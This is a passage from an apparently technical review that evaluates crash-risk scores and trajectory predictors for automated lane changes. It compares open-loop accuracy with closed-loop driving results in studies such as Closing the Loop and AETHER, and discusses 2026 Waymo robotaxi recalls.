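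The finding that predicting the lane change gives an earlier warning is convincing, because a method that does not expect the car to move over has to wait until it moves sideways. The size of the benefit is less clear. In the 31 m/s case, the automated vehicle would have needed only gentle braking after either warning, at about 0.7 m/s² after the earlier one and 1.0 m/s² after the later one. All 33 crashes had closing speeds of 2, 3 or 4 m/s. At 8 m/s, the gap would shrink by about 6 m in the same 0.76 s, so the earlier warning would matter much more.

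The test also included only cut-ins that ended in a crash, so a method that merely raised alarms more readily would have done just as well. The highD data on ordinary traffic could not show whether this had happened, because both methods gave almost all of its trajectories a collision probability of zero.

One possible reason the method might be too quick is that the printed equations convert a spread in acceleration into a spread in position as if only the latest 0.4 s step mattered. An acceleration spread of 1 m/s² then gives a position spread of only 8 cm. Actual position errors averaged 34 cm after 2 s. To match them, training would have to raise the acceleration spread to around 4 m/s², which would make the reachable area too wide. If the program follows these equations, some of the 0.76 s may come from exaggerated uncertainty.

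In more recent work, Puphal and colleagues use a simpler forecast, constant velocity along the vehicle's recorded path, to search large datasets for risky situations. Salah and colleagues describe studies from 2025 and 2026 that estimate short-term crash risk from two-dimensional time-to-collision, using tracks recorded by automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Other researchers now test how a trajectory model's errors affect the estimated risk.

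### Predicted crashes that never happened

The January 2026 study of lane changes after crashes includes such a test. Chen and colleagues counted a false crash whenever a lane changer's predicted path ran into the recorded path of a vehicle that the lane changer never hit. For models that draw random samples, one collision among 20 predicted paths counted as a false crash. The results at a 5 s horizon were as follows.

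| Model | Paths per lane change | Lane changes with a false crash |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, with predicted yielding | 20 | 1.9% |
| 2018 LSTM with convolutional pooling | 1 | 3.1% |
| Same model without predicted yielding | 20 | 5.1% |

Sampling 20 paths per lane change makes the sampled models look worse, because a single colliding path is enough to count against them. If 1.9% of the full model's lane changes have at least one collision among 20 paths, the share of all its paths that collide is between 0.1% (one colliding path in each affected case) and 1.9% (all 20 colliding). Even the upper bound is lower than the LSTM's collision rate. For the version without yielding, the range is 0.26% to 5.1%, so its individual paths may also collide less often than the LSTM's.

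The test set has about 412 lane changes. If the percentages refer to whole lane changes and not to shorter windows cut from them, they correspond to only about 8, 13 and 21 cases. The difference between 8 and 13 could easily be due to chance, while the difference between 8 and 21 is more convincing.

A larger problem is that no lane changer in the test set crashed, so the test measures only false alarms. A model that always predicted that the car would stay where it was might produce no false alarms, but it would miss every real crash. The test also rewards a model for predicting too narrow a range of paths.

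Using the other vehicles' recorded paths makes the test easier than the task on the road, where a planner has to forecast those vehicles too. It can also cause a reasonable forecast to be counted as a crash. If the lane changer had moved one second earlier, as a model predicted, the new follower might have braked, but the recording shows only what that follower did when the lane changer waited.

Chen and colleagues also compared how many predicted and actual lane changes fell into each range of two-dimensional TTC. The full model's counts were closest to the actual counts at every horizon. This test can reveal both missed and falsely predicted conflicts, but only through differences in the totals. If a model misses one dangerous lane change and falsely predicts another in the same range, the two errors cancel out. Matching predicted and actual lane changes one by one would prevent this.

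Laughter proposes similar checks for a merge-zone predictor, including how often its predicted paths collide, fall below a TTC limit or require harsh braking. These rates are useful only when compared with the same rates for the recorded paths. A predictor that produces fewer conflicts than real traffic underestimates risk, and a planner that relies on it will accept gaps it should reject.

### From near misses to crash frequency

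Extreme value theory is one way to estimate a crash rate from near misses. It fits a curve to the most severe conflicts and extends it to the point of collision, so it needs no crash records.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a version called peaks over threshold. The researcher chooses a limit, for example a TTC of 1.5 s, and measures how far below it each conflict fell. For a high enough threshold, theory says that these amounts $y$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

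$$P(Y>y)=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. A crash corresponds to a TTC of zero, so here $y=1.5$ s. Multiplying the probability by the number of conflicts a year gives the expected number of crashes.

The result depends heavily on $\xi$. With $\sigma=0.25$ s, 10,000 conflicts give these estimates:

| Shape $\xi$ | Expected crashes |
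|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 (exponential) | 25 |
| 0.1 | 91 |

With 100 observed conflicts, the standard error of the shape parameter $\xi$ is about 0.1, so even the best estimate the data allow could give a crash rate that is wrong by a factor of ten or more. With 1,000 conflicts, the standard error falls to about 0.03, which makes the estimate much more useful.

The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the observed near misses. This is plausible if the same drivers sometimes brake a little later. But if most near misses involve alert drivers who accept small gaps, and most crashes involve drivers who never looked, the near misses would contain little information about the crashes.

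The conflicts must also be independent, and they must come from similar conditions unless the model accounts for the differences. Conflicts in one recording of dense traffic may not be independent, because a single hesitant driver can cause conflicts for several followers. The surrogate measure must reach its limit in every kind of crash it is meant to predict. Same-lane TTC does not reach its limit in a sideswipe, because the vehicles touch before they share a lane.

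The theory is also harder to apply to predicted trajectories because most models are trained to reduce average error, and a low average error does little to show that a model's rarest paths are realistic. If they are not, extrapolating from them would extend the model's mistakes. Conflicts from a traffic simulator carry a similar risk, since the simulated drivers have to behave realistically in the situations that are hardest to observe.

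### Models trained on real crashes

A few researchers have recorded enough crashes to learn from them directly. For *NsBM-GAT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) filmed two busy expressway sections in Nanjing by drone over three years and captured 100 crashes, 75 of them sideswipes. They trained their model on 70 crashes from a merging section and tested it on 30 from a weaving section, where entering and exiting vehicles cross paths.

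The model represents a vehicle and up to six neighbours as a graph. One network estimates how the smallest distance to a neighbour is distributed in the seconds before a crash, and another does the same for ordinary traffic. The less the two distributions overlap, the higher the risk score. When predicting crashes up to one second ahead, the model flagged 89% of the time steps before rear-end crashes and 98% of those before sideswipes. A version without the graph network flagged 77% of the time steps before rear-end crashes.

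These percentages count time steps, not crashes. A model that gave an alarm throughout nine crashes and gave no alarm in the tenth would score 90%. A model that started its alarm 0.1 s late in every crash would also score 90%, but it would be far more useful.

The model uses curves from extreme value theory, but it does not extrapolate from near misses to a crash rate. The theory describes the extremes of long blocks of data, while the team used 0.2 s blocks with only two or three measurements each. The curves may still fit well, but the theory gives little support for extrapolating from them.

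False alarms are the main obstacle to using such a model. In the training data, the model wrongly flagged 84 of 1,835 ordinary samples (4.6%), compared with 282 for the simpler version. The study used one crash sample for every five ordinary ones, but crashes are much rarer on the road. The Nanjing recordings of lane changes after crashes contained about one crash for every four hours of video. If the camera has 50 vehicles in view at a time, that is one crash in 720,000 vehicle-seconds. A 4.6% false-alarm rate would then produce about 33,000 vehicle-seconds of false alarms for each crash.

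Many of those alarms would mark situations that deserve some caution, so the score could still help a planner choose between two gaps, but it could not justify emergency braking. Like the recordings of lane changes after crashes, the data cover only the morning peak, so the results may not apply to fast traffic.

Chen and colleagues cite a model of lane-change crashes that some of the same researchers published in *Transportation Research Part C* in 2025. It is also based on trajectories recorded before real crashes. Most other risk models are still trained on surrogate measures. *hia-gat* (2026), a graph network for motorway conflicts, is trained on labels from TTC within a lane and a separate measure for sideswipes. High accuracy on such labels would show that a network can reproduce the surrogate measures, but not that those measures predict crashes.

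### Comparing risk scores with crash rates

The 6.3% in the earlier example is the chance that two predicted rectangles overlap during one lane change if both vehicles follow their forecasts. A crash rate is different because it also reflects everything drivers do to prevent a collision. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) makes the general point that surrogate scores depend mainly on their own assumptions, because nobody has calibrated them directly against observed collisions.

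No public trajectory dataset mentioned here is large enough to check a realistic crash probability directly. Drivers in highD changed lanes about once every 4 km. If the same rate held for the roughly 5 trillion km that vehicles travel in the United States each year, the 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes would mean roughly one crash for every 2 to 5 million lane changes. Even if none of highD's 11,000 lane changes ended in a crash, that would show only that the rate is probably below one in 3,700.

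A dataset of that size can still show that a score is far too high. If a model gives highD lane changes an average crash probability of 0.1%, it predicts 11 crashes in the dataset. If there were none, the score cannot be a crash probability, though it may still rank lane changes correctly by risk.

To validate the ranking, researchers would need crashes from sites not used in training, together with all the ordinary driving recorded there. They could then report how many crashes the score predicted, how early it predicted them, and how many false alarms it produced per hour. Near misses can also help if researchers judge them by a measure outside the score's formula, such as how hard the following vehicle braked, because a score based on TTC will always appear to predict low TTC.

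Validating a crash rate takes longer. Researchers could estimate the rate at several sites from one year of near misses and publish the estimates before counting the crashes of the following years. The Nanjing merging section would be a good place to start because its 70 crashes determine the average rate to within about 23%, which is precise enough to detect an extrapolation that was wrong by a factor of ten. Chen, Liu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

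The vehicles in these tests must not act on the score. If an automated vehicle refuses every lane change that the score marks as dangerous, the predicted crashes do not happen and the score looks wrong. A company can avoid this problem by computing the score in the background while a human drives, but the result then applies to gaps that human drivers choose.

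## Prediction accuracy compared with driving performance

Displacement errors come from open-loop tests, in which researchers compare a forecast with a recording, so the forecast cannot affect what the drivers did. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the forecasts to drive, usually in a simulator, and researchers score the driving. The two kinds of test often rank models differently.

### Why an accurate forecast can lead to bad driving

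An automated vehicle acts on its forecasts, and other drivers react to what it does. Suppose a model predicts that a new follower will hold its speed, as most followers in the recordings did. The planner starts a lane change based on that forecast, and the follower accelerates to close the gap. The forecast would have scored as accurate in an open-loop test, because nobody was moving into the follower's lane in the recording.

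Most benchmarks also score a single forecast per vehicle, while a planner keeps receiving new ones. If a car in the next lane is almost equally likely to stay there or cut in, a tiny change in its measured position can make cutting in more probable, and another can reverse the order. A planner that considers only the most probable path would brake, release the brakes and brake again, even though the probabilities have barely changed.

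Displacement error also does not account for which vehicles matter to the plan or which errors would change it. Suppose a lane changer ends up 10 m ahead of the new follower. Forecasts of 25 m ahead and 5 m behind are both wrong by 15 m, but only the second reverses the order of the two vehicles.

In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) directly score whether predictors get the order of two vehicles right. They identify the order by adding up how far the direction from one vehicle to the other turns. For a lane changer that starts 10 m ahead of the follower and 3.5 m to its left, the direction from the follower to the lane changer turns 19° clockwise if the lane changer merges in front and 161° anticlockwise if it drops in behind. They tested four predictors on nuScenes, a set of city driving recordings. In some cases the predictors still had the order wrong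 just before it became inevitable. No planner used these forecasts, so the test does not show how often such mistakes would have caused a collision.

### Eight predictors and two planners

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested how much prediction accuracy helps a planner. They used the Transformer predictors MTR, Wayformer and Autobot, and a smaller version of each. MTR-Mini has half the width and half the layers of MTR, which cuts its parameters by 86%, from 65.2 million to 9.3 million. They also included a kinematic predictor, which extrapolated each road user's current motion, and an "oracle", which supplied perfect forecasts by reading the other road users' future positions from the recording.

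The team ran all eight in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, on 50 scenes of 15 s each. In every scene, the automated vehicle and another road user are at some moment on course to reach the same point within 3 s of each other. The scenes include lane changes, merges, junctions and pedestrian crossings. Perfect forecasts are possible only because the other road users replay their recorded paths whatever the automated vehicle does. Nobody could know in advance how real drivers would react.

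The single-path planner considers only the most probable path of each road user. It maximises progress along its route, with penalties for jerky driving and for coming close to a predicted path, and it relies on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. The contingency planner prepares separate plans for different predicted futures. If a car in the next lane might cut in, one plan continues and another brakes. The plans have to start identically:

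$$\mathbf{u}^{(1)}_k=\mathbf{u}^{(2)}_k=\dots\qquad\text{for }k<k_b$$

Here $\mathbf{u}^{(j)}_k$ is the steering and acceleration of plan $j$ at step $k$, and $k_b$ is the step from which the plans may differ. The vehicle therefore begins with an action that suits all the plans, such as easing off the accelerator, and commits to one plan when it is clearer what the other car will do.

The table gives the average displacement error of the best of six predicted paths during the simulated drives, the share of scenes in which the automated vehicle caused a collision, and nuPlan's driving score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene with such a collision.

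| Predictor | Error | Collisions, single-path | Collisions, contingency | Score, single-path | Score, contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 12% | 2% | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% | 0.585 | 0.790 |
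| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Kinematic | 2.93 m (one path), 1.52 m (six) | 18% | 4% | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner collided in six scenes (12%), so prediction errors cannot have caused those collisions. Some may have happened because the planner weighs distance from other road users against progress.

With the same perfect forecasts, the contingency planner collided in 2% of scenes. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute its lower collision rates to planning for several futures, but this cannot explain the difference here because a perfect forecast contains only one future. The difference may come from the way the planner searches for free corridors before it chooses a path. The planner also drove a little more slowly, averaging 8.6 m/s instead of 9.2 m/s.

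The contingency planner had fewer collisions with every predictor, 19 in 400 runs compared with 55. This consistency makes the planner's effect the most convincing result in the study, even though all the runs use the same 50 scenes.

The effect of model size is much less certain. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini collided in 2% of the 50 scenes and the full MTR in 8%, a difference of three scenes. If the two models were equally safe and their results differed in only three scenes, the same model would collide in all three a quarter of the time. With the single-path planner, MTR-Mini did worse, at 16% against 12%. Across the three designs, the full and small versions each had 20 collisions in 150 runs with the single-path planner. With the contingency planner, the full versions had 11 and the small versions had 5. The smaller networks do not appear to drive worse, which matters because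 they need less computing power, but 50 scenes are too few to show that they drive better.

A vehicle can also drive poorly despite a low collision rate. With the contingency planner, the kinematic predictor led to fewer collisions than the full MTR but had the lowest score of all. The vehicle drove more slowly and less smoothly than with any other predictor.

Bouzidi and colleagues do not give separate results for lane changes. Average speeds of 8 to 10 m/s are typical of city traffic, so these collision rates do not apply to a lane change at 30 m/s.

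### Forecasts that jump

Bouzidi and colleagues also measured temporal consistency, which is how little a forecast changes from one moment to the next. Forecasts made at $t$ and $t+\Delta t$ each contain a position for the same future moment $\tau$, so

$$\mathrm{TC}=\frac{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{t}(\tau)-\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{t+\Delta t}(\tau)\rVert}{v_t}$$

where $v_t$ is the road user's speed. A lower value means smaller jumps.

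Ranking the eight predictors by this measure gives almost the same order as ranking them by the single-path planner's score. Only MTR-Mini and Wayformer-Mini change places, and their scores differ by just 0.004. The relation disappears with the contingency planner, which already has a plan for the other future when the most probable path changes.

The evidence that jumps cause bad driving is weaker than this ranking suggests. The two Autobot versions have by far the largest jumps and the lowest single-path scores, but they also have the poorest likelihoods, so either weakness could explain their low scores. The jump measure also divides by speed, so slow road users dominate it. For a car at 10 m/s, MTR's average of 2.61 s would mean a jump of 26 m every tenth of a second, which is not believable. A better measure for lane changes would count how often the predicted lane or the predicted order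 of two vehicles changes.

An earlier study, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023), found only a weak link between temporal consistency and driving performance. Its planners controlled only the vehicle's speed, while a separate program steered it along a fixed route. Because the vehicle could not swerve in response, a forecast that jumped across a lane line may have done less harm.

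### Static and dynamic error

Tran and colleagues mainly studied how forecasts and traffic affect each other. They ran eight predictors, from a constant-velocity model to a Transformer, in a simulator with dense traffic that reacts to the automated vehicle. They tested each predictor in 50 drives with each of two planners. The simpler planner, RVO, chooses a velocity that avoids predicted collisions, while DESPOT compares many possible futures before choosing an action.

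The team measured each predictor's average displacement error in two ways. The static error came from a fixed set of drives recorded in the same simulator. The dynamic error came from drives that the predictor guided, so it includes other road users' reactions. Driving performance combined safety, speed and smoothness.

Static error did not correlate significantly with driving performance. With the DESPOT planner, larger static errors tended to accompany slightly better driving. Dynamic error correlated strongly with performance for both planners.

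Tran and colleagues calculate that the switch from static to dynamic error accounts for 77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving performance with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT. The contributions they list for different factors add up to more than 100%, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. Counting only errors about road users who could affect the plan also brought accuracy closer to driving performance, but it shifted the correlation coefficient by only 0.17 with RVO and 0.20 with DESPOT, compared with 0.77 and 1.16 for dynamic error.

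The correlation does not show that reducing dynamic error would improve the driving. A vehicle that drives smoothly may make the traffic around it easier to predict, so good driving could cause the low error. Dynamic error also cannot replace the closed-loop test, because researchers can measure it only after running that test.

Computing time also affected driving performance. The table shows DESPOT's performance when the simulator ran in real time and when the planner had 30 times as long to compute.

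| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (Transformer) | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours, with surrounding traffic | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.677 |

When the planner had to run in real time, it drove worse with every learned model than with constant-velocity prediction. With more computing time, only the LSTM gave better driving performance than constant velocity, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Faster chips have reduced the disadvantage of slower models since 2023, but every millisecond of prediction time still matters when a planner calls its predictor many times per decision.

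### Tests of whole planners

Many recent systems use a single network, with no separate predictor, to turn sensor data into the automated vehicle's own path. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) points out that this task differs from prediction because the vehicle's goal is known and the system must produce one path that a car can follow safely. For these systems, displacement error measures how far the output path is from the one a human driver took in the recording, not how well the system forecasts other vehicles.

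Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for such planners. Among seven of them, displacement error had no significant correlation with the driving score in the CARLA simulator. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, while the seven pairs in its table give −0.14, but neither is significant with so few planners.

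A safety-based open-loop score did much better. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a planned path of 4 s as

$$\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,C+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

where NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the road, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, $C$ for comfort and EP for progress. Causing a collision or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero. Among eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. Progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83, while avoiding collisions reached only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

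SafeDrive, the planner with the best safety scores, ranked only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But the version of the driving score they used for this comparison excludes those penalties and reports speed separately, so the penalties can't explain SafeDrive's low rank.

Prediction accuracy still has some value. Wang and colleagues cite research from Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of models received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. Open-loop error is therefore more reliable for tracking a company's progress on its own model than for choosing between two unrelated ones.

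Small changes to a path can have large effects on driving. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) smoothed the middle of each planned path and kept its endpoint fixed. For the planner VaVAM, this changed the distance from the human path by 3 cm and raised the closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. For another planner, UniAD, the distance grew by 3 cm, but the score still rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

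Much of VaVAM's gain comes from the comfort part of the score. On the full test set, its comfort rating rose from 14 to 97, while its collision-avoidance rating rose only from 52 to 54. But in a second simulator, whose score leaves comfort out, the share of scenes in which VaVAM caused a collision also fell, from 18.0% to 15.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 m) than in completed drives (2.0 m). This may be partly because a collision ends a drive early, before the vehicle has had much time to drift from the recorded route.

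### Training on the vehicle's own mistakes

When a model drives the vehicle, small errors take it into positions unlike those in its training examples. An LSTM decoder that receives its own predictions has the same problem. Replanning more often lets the vehicle respond sooner to other road users, but it also gives these errors more chances to build up.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) tests a remedy. During training, the model drives part of its predicted path in a simulator, predicts again from where it ends up, and learns to return to the recorded route. The predicted path is the automated vehicle's own, and the simulated vehicle follows it directly, so the test does not measure the benefit of better forecasts of other vehicles. The table shows the share of 6 s drives with a collision, on nuScenes and at a busy junction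 in Frankfurt.

| New path every | nuScenes, ordinary training | nuScenes, closed-loop training | Frankfurt, ordinary training | Frankfurt, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.69% | 2.49% | 2.07% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

With ordinary training, the collision rate in Frankfurt rose almost sevenfold as the interval between new paths fell from 3 s to 0.5 s. Closed-loop training prevented most of this increase. On nuScenes, the versions trained in these two ways were equally far from the human path at every interval, so displacement error would not have shown the difference in collisions.

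### Replayed and reactive traffic

Yadav and Meisen replayed the other vehicles' recorded paths in their tests, as did Bouzidi and colleagues. Replayed vehicles cannot brake in response to the automated vehicle. If it drives more slowly than the human driver did in the recording, the vehicle behind may hit it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often this happens. They tested four complete planners in 656 pairs of simulated drives. One drive in each pair used replayed traffic, and the other used reactive vehicles that follow their recorded paths but brake when something blocks them. Collisions that were not the planner's fault occurred in 195 drives with replayed traffic and 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the collisions with replayed traffic were rear-end collisions.

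The planner caused 139 collisions, up from 113. The change was not statistically significant, but the true increase could be as large as 10 percentage points. Bouzidi and colleagues count only collisions that the automated vehicle caused, so replayed traffic probably distorts their rates less than if they counted all collisions.

The *AETHER* rule for assigning fault is too lenient for lane changes. If a faster vehicle hits the automated vehicle from behind, the rule assigns fault to the follower and does not count the collision against the planner, even if the automated vehicle cut in too closely.

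Reactive traffic can also make an unsafe lane change look safe if the simulated followers always brake. Real followers often do not yield, as Chen and colleagues saw in Nanjing. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their simulated traffic behaves like real drivers. When they replaced it with a few simpler simulated vehicles, the outcome of about half of the drives changed from collision to no collision or the reverse, although the replacement also changed the traffic density. A simulator for lane changes needs followers that sometimes accelerate, and researchers should compare how hard the followers brake with recordings of real traffic.

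Collision counts alone can favour a planner that never changes lanes. In *Dash2Sim* (2026), which recreates roadworks from dashcam videos, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed had far fewer collisions than learned planners but made little progress. It cannot change lanes, and in one scene it stopped behind the cones. *WorkIng* (2026) has real recordings of motorway roadworks, but its closed-loop tests use simulated scenes in CARLA because a recording cannot react to the vehicle.

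### Test tracks and public roads

A track test includes real sensors, brakes and computing delays, which most simulators simplify. At 33 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s uses up 3.3 m of the gap. Engineers can repeat a cut-in many times with a dummy vehicle and compare the results with the UN formula. But the dummy follows a script, so a track test cannot show how ordinary drivers respond when an automated vehicle moves in front of them.

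Only road trials can show this. They usually start with a safety driver, or with the software running in the background while a person drives. The background setup is still an open-loop test because the software does not affect other drivers.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive at speed into closed construction zones on motorways, according to Dent's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), citing the US road safety regulator, reports that the software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures.

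Another recall followed in November. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the cars entered closed motorway lanes 11 times and are staying off motorways until Waymo has a final remedy. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives a lower count of 3,871 vehicles, which it attributes to one press report. It also reports that California had barred the robotaxis from its motorways days earlier, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes.

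None of these reports attributes a fault to a forecast of another vehicle's path. ABC13 Houston describes a fault in an earlier step, recognising where the road is open. This still matters for lane changes, because a vehicle that does not recognise that its lane is closed will not look for a gap in the next one.

Recalls also do not show how often automated lane changes go wrong. At the earlier estimate of one reported crash per 2 to 5 million human lane changes, a company would need 6 to 15 million automated ones without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles crash less often than human drivers. At one lane change every 4 km, that is 24 to 60 million km of driving. Hard braking by the new follower is far more common than a crash, so it can reveal a problem much sooner. Mattas and colleagues measured such braking near Nashville, but the automated cars had drivers supervising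 them.
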